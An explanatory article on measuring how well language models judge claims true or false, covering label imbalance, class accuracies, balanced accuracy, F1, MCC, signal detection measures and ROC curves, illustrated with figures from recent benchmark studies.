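# Measuring how well language models tell true claims from false ones: accuracy by class and the confounds that distort it

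## Claims, labels and verdicts: what a truth-judgement test measures

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text and answers questions in ordinary language. A common test of whether a model can tell truth from falsehood is to give it statements already established as true or false and count how many it judges correctly. The result is usually a single percentage, which is easy to misread. If 80 of the 100 statements in a test are false, a model that answers "false" to every statement scores 80%.

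*Same Claim, Different Judgment* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark of financial misinformation around 144 claims from the fact-checking site Snopes, of which 121 are false and 23 true. A model that always answered "false" would score 84.0%. Of the 23 models with listed results on the English claims, 12 scored lower. The best, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (2025), scored 89.6%, which is eight more correct answers than always answering "false" would give.

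Some models also give a constant answer. Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd (2025), in *LLM4SCREENLIT*, reanalysed a benchmark in which language models sorted research papers into relevant and irrelevant for a medical review. This task differs slightly from judging truth, but accuracy is calculated the same way. One small model, gemma:7b, rejected all 4,496 papers that it classified, including all 172 relevant ones. Its accuracy was still 96.17%, higher than the 91.80% scored by llama3.1:8b, which found 82 of the 172.

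### The two-by-two table

A claim is a statement the tester gives the model to judge. Its label is the recorded truth value, true or false, against which the tester scores the model's answer. Liu and colleagues take their labels from fact-checkers. In other studies, the labels come from running a program against test cases or from the rules of logic.

A model's verdict is its judgement, whatever word or letter it uses to express it. The same word can express different verdicts, depending on the question. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, asked models whether a conclusion was true and, in other prompts, whether the same conclusion was false. A "yes" to the second question is a verdict of "false". The distinction matters because some models favour a particular word. Those in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language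 Models* (2025) tended to answer "no" whatever "no" implied in the question, a tendency that produces "false" verdicts under one wording and "true" verdicts under another.

Each claim on which the model gives a verdict falls into one of four cells. Liu and colleagues report GPT-4.1's accuracy together with a separate score for each class, and if the model gave a verdict on every claim, only one set of whole numbers fits all three figures:

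| | Verdict "true" | Verdict "false" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label true | 16 | 7 | 23 |
| Label false | 8 | 113 | 121 |
| Total | 24 | 120 | 144 |

The rows give two accuracies. Accuracy on true claims, written A_T, is the share of true claims that the model judges true, which here is 16/23, or 69.6%. Accuracy on false claims, A_F, is the share of false claims that it judges false, which is 113/121, or 93.4%. Doctors call these sensitivity and specificity, and computer scientists call them the recall of each class.

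Overall accuracy is an average of the two, weighted by the make-up of the test set. If b is the base rate, meaning the share of claims that are true, then

accuracy = b × A_T + (1 − b) × A_F.

In this set b is 0.16, so A_F has more than five times the weight of A_T. A judge that always answers "false" has an A_T of 0 and an A_F of 100%, so its accuracy is 1 − b, or 84%. The same reconstruction works for the reasoning version of Qwen3-8B, a smaller model. The three judges compare as follows.

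| Judge | True claims judged true | False claims judged false | A_T | A_F | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "false" | 0 of 23 | 121 of 121 | 0% | 100% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3-8B (reasoning) | 10 of 23 | 110 of 121 | 43.5% | 90.9% | 83.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 16 of 23 | 113 of 121 | 69.6% | 93.4% | 89.6% |

Qwen3-8B recognised ten true claims but scored below the constant answer because it also accepted eleven false ones. There are several ways to combine A_T and A_F into one fairer number, but the two values already show how the model did on true and false claims separately, which the accuracy column does not.

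The class gap is the difference A_T − A_F. For GPT-4.1 it is about −24 points. People tend to err in the other direction, at least when they judge whether someone is lying. *Increasing skepticism toward potential liars* summarises a meta-analysis by Bond and DePaulo of more than 200 studies, which found that untrained people correctly judged 61% of truths and 47% of lies. That is a class gap of +14 points, which the overall accuracy of 54% doesn't show.

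The columns instead show how far to trust a given verdict. GPT-4.1 gave the verdict "true" 24 times and was right 16 times, or 67% of the time. On a set where half the claims were true, a model with the same A_T and A_F would be right about 91% of the time when it gave that verdict. The column figures depend on both the judge's ability and the share of true claims in the test, so an evaluation of the judge starts from the rows.

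### Ways of putting the question

The simplest format presents one claim and asks for a verdict. Liu and colleagues' basic prompt, for example, tells the model to determine whether the claim is "True" or "False". Psychologists call this a yes–no or "A–Not A" design. Düvel and Kopiez (2022) explain in *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* that a person doing such a task may give one answer more often than the other, especially when the items are hard and the judgements uncertain. The format doesn't prevent this, because each claim is judged separately.

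In a second format, the judge sees two statements, one true and one false, and chooses the true one. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, wrote 100 such pairs about scientific and technological developments that few lay people know about. Choosing one statement as true means rejecting the other, so the judge gives equal numbers of "true" and "false" verdicts and cannot lean towards either. If it chooses correctly on k of n pairs, it has judged k true and k false statements correctly, so A_T and A_F both equal k/n and the class gap is always zero.

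The judge can still favour one position in the pair. A judge that always picks the first statement scores 80% if the true statement comes first in 80% of the pairs. Showing every pair in both orders brings that judge's score to 50%. Carro and colleagues guarded against this bias by swapping the order of the arguments their judges read.

Models do favour particular positions and answers. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark of models that compare pairs of responses, models judging truthfulness picked the first slot both before and after the responses were swapped in 13.1% of comparisons, and the second slot both times in 2.4%. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (Chodavarapu, 2026) uses a three-way forced choice in a new benchmark of questions about images, partly to avoid a bias towards "yes". On a separate benchmark, the order of the options doubled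 one model's apparent gain from extra training and hid another's.

So the forced choice exchanges one bias for another. It is a reasonable exchange, because a tester can swap the order of two statements far more easily than cure a model of scepticism. Düvel and Kopiez add that it needs slightly fewer participants to detect the same effect. But it is less like life. A reader who meets a rumour online does not usually have the correct version beside it, and a model's readiness to say "true" may be exactly what the tester wants to know. (A prompt that offers "(A) True" and "(B) False" for a single claim is not a forced choice in this sense, though people often call it one.)

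In a third format, the tester supplies evidence, such as a news report or a company filing, and the model judges the claim against it. The label then records whether the document supports the claim. A true claim may have no support in the document, so many such tests add a third label. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) has models check claims about court decisions as supported, refuted or not found. One model, glm-4.7, wrongly accepted 1.18% of the claims that the decision contradicted, but 9.55% of those that the decision did not contain. Merging these two kinds of claim into a single "false" class would hide that difference, so the write-up should state the rule for merging.

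A model can favour one verdict even when it is given evidence. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026), Llama 3.1-70B answered "refutes" for over 85% of the claims in a climate test set, although fewer than 20% had that label. Tests in which the judge first reads a debate are similar, with the arguments taking the place of the document.

The last format produces a number. The tester can ask for a rating, as Carro and colleagues did when they had judges give their confidence from 0 to 100 along with each choice, or take the number from the model's probabilities. For example, the P(True) prompt in *Truth in Contrast* (2026) offers "(A) True" and "(B) False", and the score is the probability that the model gives to the first. A number carries more information than a verdict, but the tester has to choose a cut-off before calculating A_T and A_F.

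*Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) shows why the choice of cut-off matters. A GPT-based classifier scored claims from the fact-checker PolitiFact for how misleading they were. False or mostly false claims averaged 0.914, and true or mostly true claims averaged 0.727. The classifier separated the two groups, but using the apparently neutral cut-off of 0.5 would have labelled many true claims misleading. At the cut-off the study selected, A_F was 92.3% and A_T was 52.2%.

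### Why people run these tests

Some testers want to know how much the model itself knows and whether it will endorse a falsehood. This is harder to establish than it sounds. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, found widespread gaps in construct validity, which is whether a test measures what its makers say it measures.

Other studies test models with the aim of automating fact-checking. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) puts the number of fact-checking organisations worldwide at over 400 and their combined output at about 110,000 checks a year, which is tiny compared with what people post, so automation is appealing. The same organisations supply most of the test claims, which causes much of the imbalance between true and false claims. *M4FC* (2025) notes that many fact-checkers outside the English-speaking world never write articles about true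 claims, and for some languages in that dataset every real-world claim is false.

A third motive comes from AI safety. If models become more capable than the people who supervise them, those people, or weaker models working for them, will have to judge answers they could not have produced. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests this on problems with checkable answers. In one of the pairings, the stronger model solves 62.5% of a set of logic puzzles on its own and the judge solves only 12.5%, but the judge must decide whether the stronger model's solution is right.

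If the judge's verdicts determine the stronger model's rewards in training, rejecting a correct answer only withholds a reward, while accepting a wrong one reinforces flawed reasoning. Overall accuracy doesn't show which of these errors a judge is making.

### Confounds

A confound is something other than the ability under test that also affects the score. In the baseline used by Elasky and colleagues, a model argues for its own answer unopposed, which makes the judge more inclined to agree. In one of their programming pairings, the stronger model solves about 74% of the problems, so a judge that always agreed would score near 74%. A procedure could therefore change plain accuracy by making the judge more or less inclined to agree, without changing its ability to spot wrong answers. For this reason, they used a score that gives equal weight to the two classes, correct and incorrect answers.

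Six confounds matter most for judgements of truth:

- Label imbalance rewards a judge for favouring the commoner answer: the PolitiFact set contains 1,958 false or mostly false claims and 201 true or mostly true ones, so answering "false" throughout would score 90.7%, against about 88.6% for the classifier.
- Response bias is a leaning towards one verdict whatever the claim, as when a version of Llama 3.1 8B in *Can Large Language Models Understand As Well As Apply Patent Regulations* (2025) answered "False" to 78% of exam items, of which 54% were false.
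- Surface clues are features of a claim's form that predict its label, such as length in M4FC, where the machine-written true claims average 109 characters and the real claims 77.
- Wording can change the verdict while the meaning stays put, and Hasan and colleagues found accuracy gaps of up to 64 percentage points between questions that differed only in how they expressed a negation.
- Position affects the score when a model prefers an option or an argument because of where it appears.
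- Unequal abstention arises when one model or method declines more of the hard claims than another, since leaving those claims out of the count raises its accuracy on the rest.

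## Label imbalance and the choice of a summary score

### How the base rate can reverse a ranking

Overall accuracy is b × A_T + (1 − b) × A_F. The class accuracies A_T and A_F depend on the model, but the tester chooses the base rate b. Two testers who choose different base rates can therefore disagree about which of two models is better.

Suppose model X accepts most claims, with an A_T of 0.95 and an A_F of 0.55, while model Y rejects more, with an A_T of 0.70 and an A_F of 0.85. On a set where 70% of the claims are true, X scores 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.55 = 0.83 and Y scores 0.745. On a set where 30% are true, X scores 0.67 and Y scores 0.805. X's score on this second set is lower than the 0.70 a judge would get by always answering "false". As the share of true claims, b, rises, X's accuracy goes up and Y's goes down, and they are equal when b is 6/11, or about 55%.

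With real models too, the class balance can determine which one has the higher accuracy. *Calibrating Small Language Models for Claim Check-Worthiness Detection* (2026) compares two of Google's small models at identifying sentences worth fact-checking. This task differs from judging truth, but its results fit the same two-by-two table. On one dataset, Gemma 3 4B identified 90.0% of the check-worthy sentences and correctly rejected 43.0% of the others. The figures for Gemma 3 1B were 77.5% and 55.8%. Check-worthy sentences make up 26.5% of the dataset, so the smaller model has higher accuracy, about 62% to 55%. If they made up 73.5%, the larger model would have higher accuracy, about 78% to 72%.

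The base rate often depends on decisions that have nothing to do with the models. In *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims*, Sahitaj, Maab and colleagues (2025) collected 23,495 fact-checks from PolitiFact and removed the social media posts, because most of them were fake. They counted "half true" as true, which made 52.7% of the remaining 17,856 claims true. Counting "half true" as false would have lowered that to 32.9%. In the PolitiFact data behind *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, the base rate is 9.3%. Y would beat X by one point at 52.7%, by 12 points at 32.9% and by 25 points at 9.3%.

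### Summary scores compared

Several scores combine the cells of the table in other ways:

- Balanced accuracy is the mean of the class accuracies, (A_T + A_F) / 2.
- Youden's J is A_T + A_F − 1. It runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 for a judge that guesses.
- The floor, which comes from research on question wording, is the lower of A_T and A_F.
- F1 for the true class is the harmonic mean of A_T and precision, the share of "true" verdicts that are correct. It equals 2h / (2h + e), where h is the number of true claims judged true and e is the total number of errors. F1 for the false class replaces h with the number of false claims judged false.
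- The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between labels and verdicts, counting "true" as 1 and "false" as 0. It equals J × √[b(1 − b) / (q(1 − q))], where q is the share of verdicts that are "true".

The table applies them to X, Y and a judge that always answers "true".

| Score | X, 70% true | Y, 70% true | Always "true", 70% true | X, 30% true | Y, 30% true | Always "true", 30% true |
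|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.83 | 0.745 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.805 | 0.30 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.75 | 0.775 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.775 | 0.50 |
| Youden's J | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Floor | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0 |
| F1, true class | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| F1, false class | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0 |
| MCC | 0.57 | 0.51 | undefined | 0.47 | 0.54 | undefined |

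Balanced accuracy, J and the floor stay the same when the base rate changes. Accuracy, MCC and both F1 scores change, and all of them except F1 for the false class reverse the ranking of X and Y.

#### Balanced accuracy, J and the floor

Balanced accuracy and J are the same score on different scales, as *Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias* (2021) points out. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, interprets balanced accuracy as the chance that the model correctly judges a claim drawn at random from a randomly chosen class. It helps detect constant answers, which always score 50%. The PolitiFact classifier has a balanced accuracy of 72%, even though its plain accuracy is lower than that of always answering "false".

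Balanced accuracy hides the gap between the classes because it averages them. A judge with 0.75 accuracy on both classes gets the same balanced accuracy as X. The two Gemma models have balanced accuracies of 66.7% and 66.5%, although the larger one wrongly flagged 57% of the ordinary sentences and the smaller one 44%.

The floor separates that pair clearly, at 43% and 56%. But it doesn't reflect accuracy on the better class, so it can rank a useful judge below a coin toss. On the financial claims from Liu and colleagues, the reasoning version of Qwen3-8B has a floor of 43.5%, while a coin toss would have a floor of about 50%. Yet Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy is 67%, which is better than chance. The floor is therefore best read alongside balanced accuracy.

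#### F1

F1 for one class leaves out correct verdicts on the other class. That makes sense for a search engine, where nobody counts the irrelevant pages it didn't return, but it's a poor fit for judging truth. In the table above, when 70% of the claims are true, always answering "true" gets a higher F1 on the true class than Y does.

Liu and colleagues take F1 scores above 0.85 on false claims as a sign that models detect falsehoods reliably. But always answering "false" on their English set would score 0.913, and 12 of the 22 models score less than that. One of the 12 is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which recognised 13 of the 23 true claims and 109 of the 121 false ones, according to counts reconstructed like GPT-4.1's. Its F1 on false claims is 0.908, slightly lower than that of always answering "false", which would recognise no true claims.

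They also conclude that true claims are harder for models to classify, because F1 scores are much lower on them. The counts for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1 support this conclusion, but the F1 scores alone can't. On this set, a judge that classified 85% of each class correctly would have an F1 of 0.90 on false claims and 0.64 on true ones, only because true claims are rare.

Many papers average the two F1 scores into a "macro-F1", hoping to treat the classes equally. Opitz found two formulas in use under that name, whose results can differ by up to 0.5. In a sample of 42 overview papers for shared tasks (competitions in which teams build systems for the same problem), 23.8% gave a formula for their metric, and 73.8% gave no argument for choosing it.

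Errors in the averaging can also go unnoticed. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash has F1 scores of 0.918 and 0.679 for the two classes of Liu and colleagues' English claims. These average 0.799, but the listed macro-F1 is 0.532, which is their sum divided by three. The scoring software most likely treated unreadable answers as a third class with an F1 of zero. As a result, Gemini ranks below Qwen3-8B, which has a macro-F1 of 0.678, even though Gemini scores higher on both classes.

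#### The case for the Matthews correlation

Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, argue that accuracy and F1 can greatly overstate performance on imbalanced data, whereas MCC is high only when results are good in all four cells of the table. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021) extend the argument to balanced accuracy and J in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*.

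If a judge is right on 90% of each class and only 20 of 1,000 claims are true, it accepts 18 true claims and 98 false ones, so 84% of its "true" verdicts are wrong. Its balanced accuracy of 0.90 would mislead anyone planning to act on those verdicts. Its MCC of 0.35 reflects their unreliability much better.

But on a balanced set, the same judge has an MCC of 0.80. MCC measures how good the verdicts are for a particular mix of true and false claims. Balanced accuracy doesn't depend on that mix, so it is the better choice for comparing models or methods across test sets. MCC is useful when the test set has the same mix of claims as the setting where people will use the model. Opitz shows that an extra error can sometimes raise MCC. MCC is also undefined when a judge gives the same answer to every claim, because the formula then divides zero by zero. *TRIAGE* (2026), a guide to assessing medical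 AI, warns of this undefined case.

None of these scores can show whether Y is better than X at telling true claims from false ones or only needs more evidence before it answers "true".

### Current models err in both directions

If models always erred the same way, a tester could allow for it. They don't.

Models tend to accept too many claims when they have a source document to check against. In *When Citations Mislead?*, seven models checked 3,396 claims against the full text of decisions by New York's highest court, and recognised between 89% and 100% of the supported ones. Across all seven models, they also accepted 4.3% of the claims that the decision contradicted and 15.4% of those that it didn't contain. The hardest claims mentioned a relevant precedent that the court had not cited. Llama 3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, got 24% of those right.

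Some of these errors came from knowing too much law. In one case, the decision cited a section of a traffic statute by number, and the claim described the offence in plain English, as leaving the scene of an accident. Many models marked it as supported, although the description appears nowhere in the decision. (One could argue that the models were being reasonable here and the label was strict.)

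Accuracy on news claims was also much higher for true claims than for false ones. Yao, Sun and Xue (2025), in *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, prompted two models to write news stories around planted errors, such as a tennis final on the wrong date, and split the stories into single claims. OpenAI's GPT-4o then checked the 697 claims from its own stories, of which 165 were true. It judged 87% of the true claims and 38% of the false ones correctly, not counting a few correct verdicts with wrong reasons. It rarely called a false claim true. Most of the gap arose because it gave no verdict on 56% of the false claims, compared with 11% of the true ones.

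Giving GPT-4o search results nearly closed the gap between its accuracy on true claims (67%) and on false ones (70%). Overall accuracy rose by 20 points, from 49% to 69%, although accuracy on true claims fell by 19 points. The overall figure rose so much because three quarters of the claims were false. Balanced accuracy rose by only six points.

Models tend to err the other way on claims from fact-checking sites. *CAAFC* (2026), which presents an automated fact-checker, reports a test of Llama 3.3-70B with retrieved evidence on 196 recent claims. The model recognised 91.8% of the false claims and 75.0% of the true ones. In another test in the paper, on a nearly balanced set of factual and hallucinated items, the judge recognised 91.0% of the factual items but only 17.9% of the hallucinated ones.

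Llama 3.3-70B appears in three of these studies, and the direction of its errors changes with the task. Its figures for the financial claims are reconstructed the same way as Claude's.

| Test | Judge | A_T | A_F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial rumours, no evidence (Liu and colleagues) | Llama 3.3-70B | 74% | 91% |
| Recent fact-checked claims, with evidence (*CAAFC*) | Llama 3.3-70B | 75% | 92% |
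| Court decisions, full text (*When Citations Mislead?*) | Llama 3.3-70B | 89% | 81% |
| News claims, no evidence (Yao and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 87% | 38% |
| News claims, with search results (Yao and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 67% | 70% |

For the court decisions, A_F is the share of contradicted and absent claims that the model did not accept. The 75% for recent claims is based on only eight true claims. Even so, the class gap on one kind of claim does not reliably predict the gap on another.

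### Balancing, reweighting and reporting both classes

The simplest remedy is to build a set with equal numbers of true and false claims. Plain accuracy then equals balanced accuracy, and a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) has 750 of each. It makes each false claim by replacing the correct object in a fact with a wrong one.

Balancing Liu and colleagues' set by discarding claims would remove 98 of the 121 false ones. Writing new claims avoids this loss, but the new claims may differ from real ones in ways that reveal the correct verdict. A model may also still favour one verdict on a balanced set. *Fair Fact-Checking* reports that several models do this strongly in some languages, which lowers their accuracy. A single accuracy figure does not show which verdict a model favours. The judge in *CAAFC* that recognised 91.0% of factual items and 17.9%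 of hallucinated ones has an accuracy of 54.3%, and a judge that guessed on every item could get the same score.

A tester can also keep all the claims and reweight them. If a class makes up a share s of the test set and the tester wants it to count for a share t, each claim in that class gets the weight t/s. The classes get equal weight in Liu and colleagues' set if each true claim counts 3.13 times and each false one 0.60 times. This lowers GPT-4.1's accuracy from 89.6% to 81.5%, which is its balanced accuracy. The tester can choose weights to match any other base rate, as long as the write-up states that rate.

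Reweighting the classes doesn't make up for having few examples of one of them. With only 23 true claims, changing the verdict on one true claim moves balanced accuracy by 2.2 points, while changing the verdict on one false claim moves it by 0.4.

It also assumes that A_T and A_F would stay the same in the new mix, which is only safe if each class contains the same sort of claims as before. The court-decision benchmark has two contradicted claims for every absent one, and Llama 3.3-70B accepts 19% of these false claims. If the proportions were reversed, it would accept 34%. The mix of claims within the true class can matter too. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 wrongly called legitimate entertainment stories fake more often than legitimate hard news, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash showed no such difference. For the first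 two models, A_T would fall if a tester included a larger share of entertainment stories among the true items, even with the base rate unchanged.

Reporting A_T and A_F with the number of claims in each class is the best of the remedies, and requires only one extra column. A reader can use these figures to calculate accuracy at any base rate and every other score in the comparison above. Opitz recommends the same when there are few classes, and notes that class accuracies can be used to estimate precision on a new set, but old precision figures can't be used to recover class accuracies on that set.

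### When an unbalanced test is right

In use, models rarely receive equal numbers of true and false claims. Lawyers overwhelmingly cite decisions that support their arguments, so a tool for checking citations will receive mostly true claims. The proportion of true claims determines how much work the tool creates.

Suppose 20 of every 1,000 citations are bad. At the rates in *When Citations Mislead?*, glm-4.7, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, would flag about 19 bad citations and 10 sound ones, few enough for a lawyer to check easily. Llama 3.3-70B would flag about 16 bad ones and 108 sound ones. A lawyer who finds that seven in eight flags are false alarms will probably stop reading them. The models' balanced accuracies, about 98% and 85%, give little indication that most of Llama's flags would be false alarms.

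The two kinds of error may also differ in cost. If rejecting a true claim costs c_T and accepting a false one costs c_F, the expected cost per claim is

b × (1 − A_T) × c_T + (1 − b) × (1 − A_F) × c_F.

If both kinds of error are weighted equally, this is the error rate, and X does better than Y when 70% of the claims are true. If accepting a false claim is weighted more than about 1.9 times as heavily as rejecting a true one, Y is the better choice even on that set. Using plain accuracy means weighting both errors equally, whether or not the tester has thought about it.

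On the court-decision benchmark, the choice of score changes which model ranks higher. Kimi K2 Thinking is more accurate than glm-4.7, at 95% against 94%, but accepts slightly more bad claims, 4.36% against 3.97%. glm-4.7 has lower accuracy because it labels about 11% of the absent claims as contradicted. This is an error in a three-way test, but it does no harm to a lawyer who only wants to know whether the citation supports the claim.

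A test set with a realistic mix of claims still needs enough of the rare class. The recent claims in *CAAFC* include 182 false, 8 true and 6 unverifiable ones. The fact-checker was 90.8% accurate on them, but always answering "false" would score 92.9%. Only 6 of its 18 "true" verdicts were right. Because there are only eight true claims, getting one more of them right would raise A_T from 75% to 88%. To assess performance on a skewed population, it is better to measure A_T and A_F on many claims of each kind from that population, then weight them by the population's base rate and how much each kind of error matters.

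## Telling better discrimination from a shift towards one answer

Model Y has a higher balanced accuracy than model X, but the difference could come from better judgement or only from a better-placed threshold. Signal detection theory measures judgement and threshold placement separately. Radar engineers drew its first curves during the Second World War, when operators had to decide whether a faint signal was an aircraft, and psychologists soon adopted the theory to study perception.

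### Evidence and the criterion

In the theory, every claim gives the judge some amount of evidence that it is true. True claims tend to give more evidence than false ones, but the two groups overlap. The judge answers "true" whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold, called the criterion. Moving the threshold reduces errors on one class and adds errors on the other. The judge can reduce both kinds of error only if the two groups overlap less.

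In the simplest version, the evidence in each class follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the centres of the two curves is d′ ("d-prime"), which measures discrimination. If zero is set midway between the centres, the true claims centre on d′/2 and the false ones on −d′/2. The threshold's position on this scale is c.

Two rates are enough to find both numbers. The hit rate H is another name for A_T. The false-alarm rate FA is the share of false claims judged true, or 1 − A_F. The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve: z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.2) is −0.84. In these terms, z(H) = d′/2 − c and z(FA) = −d′/2 − c. Subtracting the equations gives d′, and adding them gives c:

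d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

A judge that guesses has a d′ of 0. When c is 0, the judge has the same error rate on both classes. A positive c means the judge needs more evidence before it answers "true", and a negative c means it needs less.

X's A_T of 0.95 and A_F of 0.55 give a d′ of 1.77 and a c of −0.76. Y's 0.70 and 0.85 give a d′ of 1.56 and a c of +0.26. X therefore discriminates better, but balanced accuracy ranks Y higher because X's threshold is further from the midpoint, where c is 0. If both thresholds were at the midpoint, balanced accuracy would be 81% for X and 78% for Y.

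Real models show the same pattern. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied whether models take actions, such as calling a software tool, at the right times. On one benchmark, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64. Gemma rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi called it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have. Improving them would mean getting Gemma to call the tool more often and Phi less often.

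The calculation also helps explain why Llama 3.3-70B rejected too many true financial claims but accepted too many false claims about court decisions. Its d′ is about 2.0 on the financial claims and 2.1 on the court decisions, while its c is +0.35 on the former and −0.17 on the latter. The two tests differ in difficulty and format, and there are only 23 true financial claims, so the match in d′ may be partly luck. But the difference in c alone is enough to explain the model's opposite errors. Dong and colleagues likewise found that the criterion they measured on their own questions didn't consistently predict the criterion on other benchmarks.

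### What a sceptical prompt does to the scores

Suppose a model has an A_T of 0.80 and an A_F of 0.60. A tester adds a sentence to the prompt urging the model to be sceptical, and A_T falls to 0.60 while A_F rises to 0.80. The table shows both cases and a third, in which a stronger prompt raises c to 1 without changing d′.

| | Original prompt | Sceptical prompt | Very sceptical prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
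| A_T | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| A_F | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| d′ | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| c | −0.29 | +0.29 | +1.00 |
| Accuracy, 70% of claims false | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Accuracy, 70% of claims true | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.63 |

On a set where 70% of the claims are false, the sceptical prompt raises accuracy from 0.66 to 0.74. On a set where 70% are true, it lowers accuracy by eight points. In both cases d′ is unchanged, because z(0.80) − z(0.40) and z(0.60) − z(0.20) both equal 0.84 + 0.25, or about 1.1.

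Balanced accuracy stays at 0.70, which correctly reflects unchanged discrimination, but only because c moved from one side of zero to the same distance on the other. For a given d′, balanced accuracy is highest when c is 0 and falls as c moves away from 0, which is why the very sceptical prompt scores 0.63. A method that brought c back to 0 under that prompt would raise balanced accuracy from 0.63 to 0.71 without making the model better at telling true claims from false ones.

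A gain that comes only from shifting the threshold can still be useful, since a model that rejects two thirds of true claims is a poor fact-checker. But a tester can often shift the threshold easily by changing a cut-off or a line of the prompt. If a debate or a round of training achieves no more than that, it should be compared with the simpler fix.

To shift the criterion, Dong and colleagues added a fixed direction to a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, and then trained the model to imitate the altered copy. This worked in four models from three developers, without a significant change in discrimination. On other benchmarks, accuracy rose where the model had initially acted too rarely and fell where it had acted too often. By contrast, training on correct answers both raised discrimination and shifted the criterion. Many methods probably change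 both discrimination and the criterion, so a tester should expect to report each one.

The criterion, c, also reflects any bias towards a particular word. If a model tends to answer "no" whatever the question, and "no" means "false", its c will suggest a bias towards judging claims false even if its threshold on the evidence is neutral. Dong and colleagues separated the two effects by also asking reversed questions, in which "no" meant that the model should act. In four of the 16 models tested this way, the apparent bias against acting was almost entirely a bias towards the word "no". The other twelve were still biased against acting after the adjustment.

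### Rates of 0 and 1

The formulas give no finite value for a model that accepts every true claim or rejects every false one, because z(1) and z(0) are infinite. The usual fix is the log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of "true" verdicts and 1 to the number of claims in each class. A model that accepted all 23 true claims in Liu and colleagues' financial set would then have an H of 23.5/24, or 0.979.

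On unbalanced sets, the correction can produce a nonzero d′ even when a judge can't tell the classes apart. A judge that always answers "false" on those financial claims gets an H of 0.5/24 and an FA of 0.5/122, which gives a d′ of 0.61. The tester can remove this artefact by adding each class's share of the test set (0.16 for true claims and 0.84 for false ones) to both of that class's cells instead of 0.5. A simpler option is to report that the model always gave the same answer.

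Any correction also limits how high d′ can go, and that limit depends on the number of claims. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) calculates d′ from ranked scores and caps them in a similar way. The highest possible d′ is then 3.64 with 100 pairs of true and false statements, and 4.54 with 748 pairs. Two near-perfect models can therefore have different values of d′ only because they were tested on sets of different sizes.

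### ROC curves and the area under them

With only one pair of rates, a tester has to rely on the bell curves. Ratings or probabilities allow a more direct measurement.

Say a model gives three true claims probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two false claims 0.7 and 0.3. If the tester counts anything above 0.5 as "true", H is 1 and FA is 0.5. With a cut-off of 0.75, H is 0.67 and FA is 0. Plotting H against FA for every cut-off gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A guessing judge's curve runs along the diagonal, and a good judge's bends towards the corner where H is 1 and FA is 0.

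The area under the curve, or AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. In the example, the true claim scores higher in five of the six pairings, so the AUC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC doesn't depend on the base rate or on any one cut-off, and adding the same amount to every score leaves it unchanged. If the bell-curve assumption holds, d′ = √2 × z(AUC), so the d′ of 1.10 in the sceptical-prompt example corresponds to an AUC of 0.78.

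The AUC is also the accuracy that an unbiased judge would reach in a forced choice between one true and one false statement. A judge with a d′ of 1.10 gets at most 71% of single claims right on a balanced set, but 78% of pairs, because a pair gives it two pieces of evidence to compare. A tester who switches from single claims to pairs could mistake this seven-point rise for better discrimination.

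Scores are especially useful when verdicts hardly vary. Laubrock asked six openly available models, before and after the training that turns them into assistants, whether German texts came from a human or an AI. In 23 of 36 conditions, the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts, so verdicts alone would have shown almost nothing about discrimination. The probabilities behind the verdicts still ranked the texts, and several models ranked them the wrong way round, with an AUC below 0.5. A badly placed threshold can't cause this, because it doesn't affect the ranking.

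The AUC still can't replace A_T and A_F, because people who use a model get its verdicts at one cut-off, and the AUC doesn't show whether that cut-off is sensible. For example, 0.5 was not a sensible cut-off for the PolitiFact classifier.

### Warnings that lower trust in everything

*Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether several kinds of warning make models better at spotting misinformation, and measured AUC and c separately. Three models rated the credibility of 500 items on a scale from 1 to 7. Half the items were genuine information restated from public agencies' guidance. Language models wrote the other half, under instructions to produce misleading stories about elections, health, finance, education and public services.

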